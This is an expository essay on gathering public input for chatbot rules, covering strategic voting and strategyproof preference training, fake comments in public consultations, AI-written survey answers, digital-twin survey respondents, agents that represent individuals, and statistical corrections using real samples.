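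A rule can avoid the theorem's result if it doesn't meet one of the conditions. Nobody has a reason to lie in a majority vote between two options. The median works because the preferences people can have are limited, and some lotteries work because they use chance. The theorem also proves only that an opportunity to gain by lying exists somewhere, not how often one arises or how easily a voter could spot it.

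Anthropic's participants voted on one statement at a time, but the constitution had a limited number of places for statements. Someone who cared about one statement above all could have helped it by voting against other popular statements they agreed with. If each vote had been a separate choice between two options, they would have had no reason to vote against their real views.

### Lone liars, blocs and fake accounts

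As the number of participants grows, one person who reports 10 instead of 8 has less effect on the average, but a bloc that does this has just as much effect if its share of the participants stays the same.

| Participants | Rise in the average if one person exaggerates | Rise if a tenth of participants do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000002 | 0.2 |

A small bloc can change a result that depends on a cut-off. Suppose that in Anthropic's exercise, 59 of the 70 voters in one opinion group agreed with a statement, and the other group's agreement rate was 85%. The statement's consensus score would be about 0.71, just below the cut-off of 0.723. If ten more voters in the first group agreed with it, equal to 1% of all participants, the score would rise to 0.73 and the statement would enter the constitution.

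The median protects against exaggerated answers but not against fake participants. If honest answers are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average and the median are both 5. If fake accounts that all report 10 are then added until they make up a tenth of the total, the average rises to 5.5 and the median to about 5.6. One person with thousands of accounts can act like a bloc of participants, so a larger consultation is safer only if each participant is a different person.

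### Raters who know they are training a model

Standard preference-based training is open to the same kind of tactics when it ranks answers by their average share of comparisons won. In the example of the weak business plan, the mixture of criticism and encouragement came first with 67%, ahead of blunt criticism with 60%. The majority group preferred blunt criticism, and its members could make it win by ranking a refusal second when it was really their last choice. If all of them did this, the mixture would fall to 47%, but just over a third of them would be enough to change the winner.

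The tactic is also risky. If the whole group used it, the refusal would rise to 53%, seven points short of winning, even though nobody truly ranks it above third.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only two raters. Put in terms of chatbots, one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while answer B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on warmth. If both raters are honest, A gives a total satisfaction of 1 and B gives 0.75, so training favours A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so training favours B. The first rater's actual satisfaction then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero.

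A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two training methods designed for raters who disagree are not strategyproof. One of them is meant to protect the least satisfied. For the other, they prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

Strategyproof methods can also do badly. With k raters, any such method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof treats the training problem as a vote and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for everyone else.

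To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add assumptions and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature of an answer. It then picks the behaviour that does best under the least favourable estimate consistent with the data. Their upper bound on what a rater can gain by lying halves each time the number of comparisons per rater quadruples.

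This method loses some accuracy even when everyone is honest, because the median can differ from the average that would maximise total satisfaction. That part of the loss shrinks as the number of raters grows. Another part comes from errors in estimating preferences, and the guaranteed upper limit on it rises with the number of raters. Keeping that limit constant when the number of raters doubles takes about four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total. The method also assumes that developers can adjust every feature of an answer independently, which isn't always possible with real chatbots, since an answer can't be both very short and very detailed.

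### A lottery among raters

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that use chance. In the simplest, known as random dictatorship, the system picks a random participant for each question and answers as that person would. Participants can't gain by lying, because a person's report matters only when the system picks them, and then the truth gets them the answer they want. Instead of running the lottery each time, developers can train a single model that matches its average effect exactly or as closely as they like.

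Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of real human choices to calculate how much satisfaction the lottery would lose. They compared it with the model that would maximise total satisfaction, counting only the benefit over choosing at random.

| Choice | Benefit lost through the lottery |
|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which chatbot answer is better | 26.0% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% |
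| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 41.8% |

The loss was larger where majorities were narrower, because the lottery then picks the minority's answer more often. In theory, the loss has no upper limit. For example, if a few people care enormously about a question and everyone else leans slightly the other way, the lottery will nearly always decide against those few.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that standard training can behave like this lottery. If raters are perfectly consistent and the training questions match the ones users ask, the model acts on average as if it followed a random rater each time, so raters have no reason to lie. The business plan example turned out differently because it assumed that the chatbot always gives the highest-scoring response. But real raters are inconsistent, so someone who would honestly choose one answer 70% of the time could gain by choosing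 it every time.

### Fake voices in open consultations

The clearest evidence that people manipulate public input comes from government consultations. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, nearly 18 million of which were fake, according to the New York Attorney General (Arbel, 2021).

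Government Technology, a trade publication, attributes about 8.5 million of the fake comments to a campaign funded by the broadband industry and 7.7 million to a 19-year-old college student. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, so a sponsor that pays others to collect support may get fakes without asking for them. The student's comments show that size does little to protect a consultation when one person can pose as millions.

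Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, pointed out that investigators had caught this fraud because it was relatively crude, and warned that AI would make such comments look genuine. A later case partly fits that warning. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing it. According to a Los Angeles Times article republished by Government Technology, those comments came from CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform.

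Canary Media reports that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired the company. According to a campaigners' statement published by CleanTechnica (2026), the agency's staff contacted a sample of the named authors, and at least three said they had not written the comments. Three denials are not enough to establish how many of the 20,000 comments were fake. Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote, though it would have been a tie if one board member had changed sides.

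SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes similar problems in several American communities, where officials received large numbers of apparently fake messages against renewable energy.

Even the number of comments can be wrong. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes how the US government's main comment website let people say how many others they represented, and added that number to the published total. In a test, Marcum and Haddad raised one consultation's count from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, but the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the question from the form in September 2026.

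### AI-written answers in paid surveys

Most AI elicitation projects recruit through survey companies rather than letting anyone take part, so the more relevant risk is that participants let AI answer for them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, ran the same survey on seven platforms and with 211 people they watched in person. They used five tests that AI agents often failed and humans rarely failed.

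Only 2.4% of the people in the room failed any of the five checks. Online, the rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, which was not significantly higher, to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Online participants who paste text or look up answers can also fail, so these rates are not an exact measure of how many participants were AI agents.

An earlier study found a much smaller problem. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text probably not written by a human. MTurk was again the exception, at about 16%. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that an AI agent could pass as a survey participant, objected that outsiders couldn't check the tool.

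Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish between people who get help from AI, agents that fill in a survey after a human gives them the link, and agents that operate on a survey platform without human involvement. They argue that nobody has demonstrated the third kind, which would have to build a believable history and get past checks on devices and behaviour. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is useful.

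Help from AI is probably the most common of the three. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but many of the answers read as if a chatbot had written them. Rilla and colleagues warn that such answers vary less than human ones and lean towards Western views. Using them in a project about AI behaviour would be circular, because a chatbot's existing views would become part of the target for training the next one.

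These answers can change results. When Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people they had watched. Removing the suspect responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, closing about three quarters of the gap. Some of the removed answers may have been sincere, since people who use AI for surveys probably do think it is acceptable.

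Most survey cheats seem to want the fee, and have no reason to push the result in a particular direction. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and it was never caught. It cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1, so anyone using it to collect the fee would lose money. But a company with a large stake in a chatbot's rules might consider that a small price for influencing them.

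### Evidence from AI projects

Strategic answering in AI elicitation seems so far to have been predicted but not observed. The published accounts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises and the moral graph report no cases of it, and the work on strategic raters is mathematical. The closest to an observed case comes from the Moral Machine, an open online experiment in which millions of people faced trolley problems. Wojtowicz and colleagues screened bots out of its data before using it, but the bots may not have been meant to influence the result.

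The lack of known cases of strategic answering is only mildly reassuring, because a strategic score of 10 looks the same as a sincere one and participants in these projects had little to gain. A developer could test for strategic answers by telling a random half of participants that their answers are for research and the other half that their answers will set a product's rules. If the second half gave more extreme answers, some of them might be answering strategically, though they might also be taking the questions more seriously.

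### Defences and their costs

Identity checks are the obvious response to fake accounts. In Bowling Green, Polis recognised people only by a browser cookie, which made it easy both to join and to cheat. Enríquez and colleagues describe deliberation platforms that verify who people are but let them take part under a pseudonym, and that limit how much each person can contribute. Verification still excludes people who have no identity documents or don't trust the organiser with them, and it doesn't stop real people from coordinating their answers.

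A name on a form doesn't prove who submitted it. The fake FCC comments, as Farrell and Schneier note, appeared to come from real citizens. Organisers can check by contacting a random sample of participants, as the Californian agency did. If a fifth of the comments are fake, contacting 20 of the people named has a 99% chance of reaching at least one who didn't write, provided everyone replies truthfully.

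Tests for AI use can exclude honest people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues started with 12 tests and dropped several that more than 16% of verified humans had failed. Live video interviews are harder to fake, but Rilla and colleagues note that these interviews raise privacy concerns and take far more staff time. Removing suspicious answers can also change the outcome. In the data behind *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of what was harmful on 18.6% of prompts, although inconsistent people aren't necessarily dishonest.

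Payment can reward honesty as well as attendance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people according to how their answers compare with other people's, which is useful when no one can check whether the answers are true. The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. But someone with an unusual view then earns more by hiding it, which is a serious flaw in a project meant to find out what minorities want. More sophisticated schemes reduce this problem but are harder to explain to participants. None would deter a campaign with more at stake than the payment.

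*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies ways to keep workers truthful when a company retrains its model repeatedly, for example in a navigation app. The company can learn which drivers to trust because their reports of traffic jams can be checked, but nobody can check a report of someone's values in the same way.

Changing the voting rule keeps the process as open as before, but it limits what the organiser can learn. Median-type rules ignore how strongly people feel, and they need questions with answers on a scale. Consensus scores across groups, such as Polis's, make it hard for a bloc in one group to push a statement through alone. But a bloc large enough to form its own group can block any statement by rejecting it, and the organiser may end up with only bland rules that nobody bothered to oppose.

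Selection by lottery is the best protection against organised campaigns, because campaigners can't choose to take part. If 20,000 people in a country of 260 million adults belong to a campaign, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none of them. Even if every campaigner who is invited accepts and only 2% of other people do, about four of the 1,000 participants will be campaigners. In an open consultation the size of Bowling Green's, the same 20,000 could outnumber everyone else.

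Random selection excludes people who care about the issue unless they happen to be drawn, and the organiser may miss what they know. Each member of a small panel also has more influence than a voter in a large consultation, so members have more reason to answer tactically and lobbyists have more reason to approach them. An organiser can partly make up for the exclusion by letting anyone propose rules and having a random sample vote on them. A campaign could then flood moderators with proposals, but it could not vote them into the result.

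## AI stand-ins for people who were not asked

Choosing participants by lottery keeps campaigners out, but even if 1,000 people answer frankly, hundreds of millions of a chatbot's users are never asked. Some researchers propose using language models to supply the missing answers. A model can fill in votes that participants had no time to cast, or answer a survey in place of people who never took part. It can also act as an agent for a named person, arguing for what that person has said they want.

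### Filling in missing votes

Missing votes are the easiest of these to predict, because the software has some of the person's real votes, as well as other people's votes on the same statement. Polis and Remesh both fill in missing votes this way.

Language models predict people's answers less accurately when nobody has answered the question yet. *Synthetic respondents*, a research review, describes a study by Kim and Lee (2024), who trained a language model on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They scored its predictions by AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of "yes" to a random person who said yes than to one who said no. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The model scored 0.87 on questions in its training data and 0.73 on questions that were new to it. A developer could therefore trust a predicted vote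 more on a statement that hundreds of people have seen than on a rule that staff have just drafted.

### Synthetic survey respondents

Researchers call a set of simulated survey respondents a silicon sample. In the simplest kind, they give a language model a few traits, such as age, sex and party, and ask it to answer as a person with those traits would. A digital twin is more elaborate. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes it as a language model combined with rich information about one particular person, whose behaviour it is supposed to mimic.

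An early study of AI twins was encouraging. Researchers interviewed over 1,000 people, built a twin of each from the transcript, and reported a relative accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is how often the twins match people's answers, divided by how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, a relative accuracy of 85% means the twins match them 68% of the time.

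Later tests went worse. In one, described in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), Pew Research Center researchers gave AI models profiles of individuals and compared the resulting twins' answers with high-quality polls. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, especially for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

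A model could produce both errors by giving every twin its group's most common answer. Suppose 70% of one group and 40% of another support a rule. Support among the twins would be 100% in the first group and zero in the second. If 60% of both groups support a different rule, all the twins would support it. An organiser looking for common ground would see a total split over the first rule and complete agreement on the second, when the groups actually differ by 30 percentage points on the first and 40% of each group do not support the second.

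The size of such errors depends on the question. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a separate test by the survey company Verasight. Its twins came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Increasing the number of twins from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Using newer models and adding live news didn't help either.

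The error was 6.6 points for the whole sample but larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel when groups are combined. If a model underestimates support by 14 points among Democrats and overestimates it by 12 points among an equal number of Republicans, its estimate for the two groups together is only one point too low.

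Verasight's twins pulled every party towards an even split, while Pew's exaggerated the differences between groups. A developer therefore can't assume that stand-ins err in a known direction and adjust for it. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that reordering the facts in a profile could change a model's estimate of public opinion by ten points or more. They also found that models performed much worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans, although stand-ins would be most useful for hard-to-reach people.

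Verasight sells surveys of real people, and Pew's method depends on them, so both have some interest in synthetic samples failing. Pew's own rule is that real people answer its surveys and that it does not use AI to model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is*). But academics have found similar problems. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they modelled. Another study in the review, by Peng and colleagues (2025), compared twins with the people they modelled on 164 outcomes and found an average correlation of only 0.20.

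Elections are a fairer test, because synthetic data and human polls can both be checked against the result. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic data typically missed the margin by 8.3 points and averages of ordinary polls missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* With so few races, luck could explain some of that difference. Synthetic data can be useful when past polls and election results contain most of the answer, but nobody has a comparable record of how people want a chatbot to treat a suicidal user or a political joke. Verasight's twins did worst on newer, less prominent questions, and questions about AI behaviour are probably of that kind.

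Running the simulation again doesn't reveal these errors. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes how Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The synthetic samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but not equally good at reproducing the human ones. Agreement between two human groups is some evidence about the public, but a second simulation may just repeat the model's mistakes.

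### Agents that speak for a named person

An agent has the advantage that the person it represents can tell it what they want. Anthis and colleagues call such representatives pluralistic agents. In their November 2026 study of AI safety budgets, each participant went through three processes in random order:

- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents, each playing an invented character.
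- With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed the person and then took their place in the debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four mock ones.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited participants through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. At the end, participants rated direct discussion an average of 7.6 on a ten-point scale, the agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1.

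In the headline result, agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. On a questionnaire that participants answered after each process, agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI, and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. Agents recovered a little over half of the gap in the final comparison, and only about 40% (0.08 of 0.20) in the ratings people gave during a process. They did best on fairness, where they recovered 82% and the remaining difference from direct discussion was not statistically significant.

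The benchmark for all these percentages is a debate with four machines. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study. Each debate also included only one real person's views, so the experiment can't show whether agents for five real people would settle on the budget those five would have chosen together, which is what a developer would most want to know.

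One result suggests that AI agents might not capture people's considered opinions. Participants changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points during direct discussion and by 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of both changes may be inconsistency, since people rarely give the same four numbers twice. But an agent argues for what the person thought at the interview and can't detect when that person would have changed their mind. This is a serious limitation for a developer who wants considered opinion.

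### How instructions change an agent's influence

Before recruiting people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates in which simulated characters gave the agents their instructions. They varied six things at random and measured how closely the group's final budget matched the one each character had wanted.

Characters had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages (the range was about five to 100 words) or to be less cooperative. Stating exact numbers also increased influence. Exaggerated numbers worked better than none but less well than honest ones, which is mildly reassuring because it gives people less reason to exaggerate strategically. Agents that spoke later had more influence. Telling an agent to use logic or personal stories made no significant difference.

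Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on any of the four other models, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. If participants brought their own agents, people who could afford a better model might get more of what they wanted. An organiser can prevent this by giving everyone the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often an agent may speak.

Stubbornness is harder to remove because people like it in their own agent. In the human experiment, participants with less cooperative agents were more likely to prefer being represented over taking part themselves. One participant with a milder agent complained that it had been "steamrolled". A company that tuned its agents to satisfy their users could end up with agents that refuse to compromise. If everyone's agent were equally stubborn, nobody would gain an advantage and the debate would be much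 less useful. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people would manipulate such a system.

### Why stand-ins copy the sample's bias

A model trained on a small group's answers also learns any ways in which that group's views differ from those of people who did not take part. In the earlier example, 60% of volunteers supported a rule but only 43% of the public did, because supporters were twice as likely to take part. If a developer trains a model on the volunteers' answers and uses it to simulate a million people, the simulation will show about 60% support, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. That small standard error makes the estimate look very precise, but it is still 17 points too high.

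Matching the simulated people to the census doesn't solve this if supporters are twice as likely to volunteer in every age group and region. The model would overestimate support for the rule among 60-year-old women in the north, for example, and apply that error to all of them. Agents have the same problem because they represent only people who agreed to an interview. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people who already used AI and felt positive about it were more satisfied with all three processes, so approval could be lower among people who avoid AI.

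Developers can use a model without training it further on volunteers' answers, but its original training text also has a selection bias, since some people write far more online than others.

### Combining a few real answers with many predictions

Statisticians have a way to use predictions without trusting them. The organiser puts the question to a random sample of real people and has the model predict answers for those people and for everyone else. The estimate is

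average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among the people asked

Suppose the model predicts that 70% of the population supports the rule. Among 400 people drawn at random, it predicts 71% support, but only 62% support the rule. The model has overestimated by nine points, so the organiser subtracts nine from 70 and estimates support at 61%.

This estimate is right on average over all the samples the organiser could have drawn, however bad the model is. A worse model only makes it less precise. Machine-learning researchers call a recent family of such methods prediction-powered inference. Some versions give the predictions less weight when they are inaccurate, so that a useless model barely reduces precision in large samples.

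The gain depends on r, the correlation between people's real answers and the AI's predictions of those answers. With the best weighting and predictions for a very large population, n real answers give an estimate about as precise as n/(1 − r²) real answers would give without predictions.

| Correlation between real and predicted answers | What 400 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 417 |
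| 0.50 | 533 |
| 0.70 | 784 |
| 0.90 | 2,105 |

At the average correlation that Peng and colleagues found, a complete set of digital twins would be worth 17 extra interviews.

The guarantee applies only to questions that the organiser puts to a random sample of real people. If the 400 are volunteers, the correction carries their bias into the estimate. The correction also doesn't fix the results for small groups. If the 400 include six Black Republicans, their answers are far too few to show how wrong the model is about other Black Republicans.

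The 400 answers also have to come from real people, because if AI agents supplied some of them, the organiser would be partly correcting one model with another. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from surveys that anyone can join. Cheating on Pew's own panel would earn them only about $22 a month, as the panel limits each person to one account and invites them to fewer than two surveys a month on average.

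Just showing a model real answers and asking it to simulate the rest gives no such guarantee, because nobody measures how far the simulated answers are from real ones.

### When people cannot take part

The best argument for stand-ins is that they could bring public input to decisions that would otherwise have none. Anthis and colleagues mention technical subjects that people would need substantial training to discuss, and policies that depend on information a company or government can't share. For example, an AI company deciding how to respond to an unpublished security flaw can't explain it to 1,000 strangers, but it could give the details to agents that had interviewed those people about how they weigh secrecy against safety. Agents could also attend far more discussions than people have time for. The study by Anthis and colleagues didn't test confidential or highly technical subjects,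 so it may understate these benefits. It may also understate the risks, because people can't check what an agent said on their behalf if they aren't allowed to read the discussion.

Even a perfectly accurate stand-in faces the objection that predicting someone's consent is different from getting it. A bank that knows a customer would accept a loan still needs the customer's signature. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract does not bind people as an actual one does, and the same seems true of a hypothetical vote. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* argues that in many policy decisions legitimacy comes from giving a voice to those most affected, which a statistical match doesn't do.

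Neither a survey nor a simulation with AI stand-ins should be presented as the public's consent, since both only estimate what people think. A defender of stand-ins could rightly point out that when 1,000 people answer a survey about chatbots, the other 300 million haven't consented to anything. But people in a survey can still surprise the organiser by rejecting the question or raising something nobody had considered. *AI polls are fake polls* argues that synthetic samples can't replace polls because a simulation, unlike a poll, produces no new data about people.

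People accept predicted consent in some medical cases. When a patient is unconscious and can't be asked, doctors may ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. That reasoning supports using stand-ins when people can't participate, but it doesn't justify using them when a developer could have asked people and chose not to in order to save money.

Pluralistic agents have a stronger claim to represent people than simulated survey-takers do, because a real person has chosen to be represented, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy. That permission carries weight only to the extent that the person understands what the agent may agree to. Some participants felt they had lost control after the interview, and one wanted "more human involvement and not just in the very beginning". Letting people approve or reject the final policy would replace a prediction of their decision with the decision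 itself, although someone whose agent attends 50 discussions a week will probably approve most of the resulting policies without reading them.
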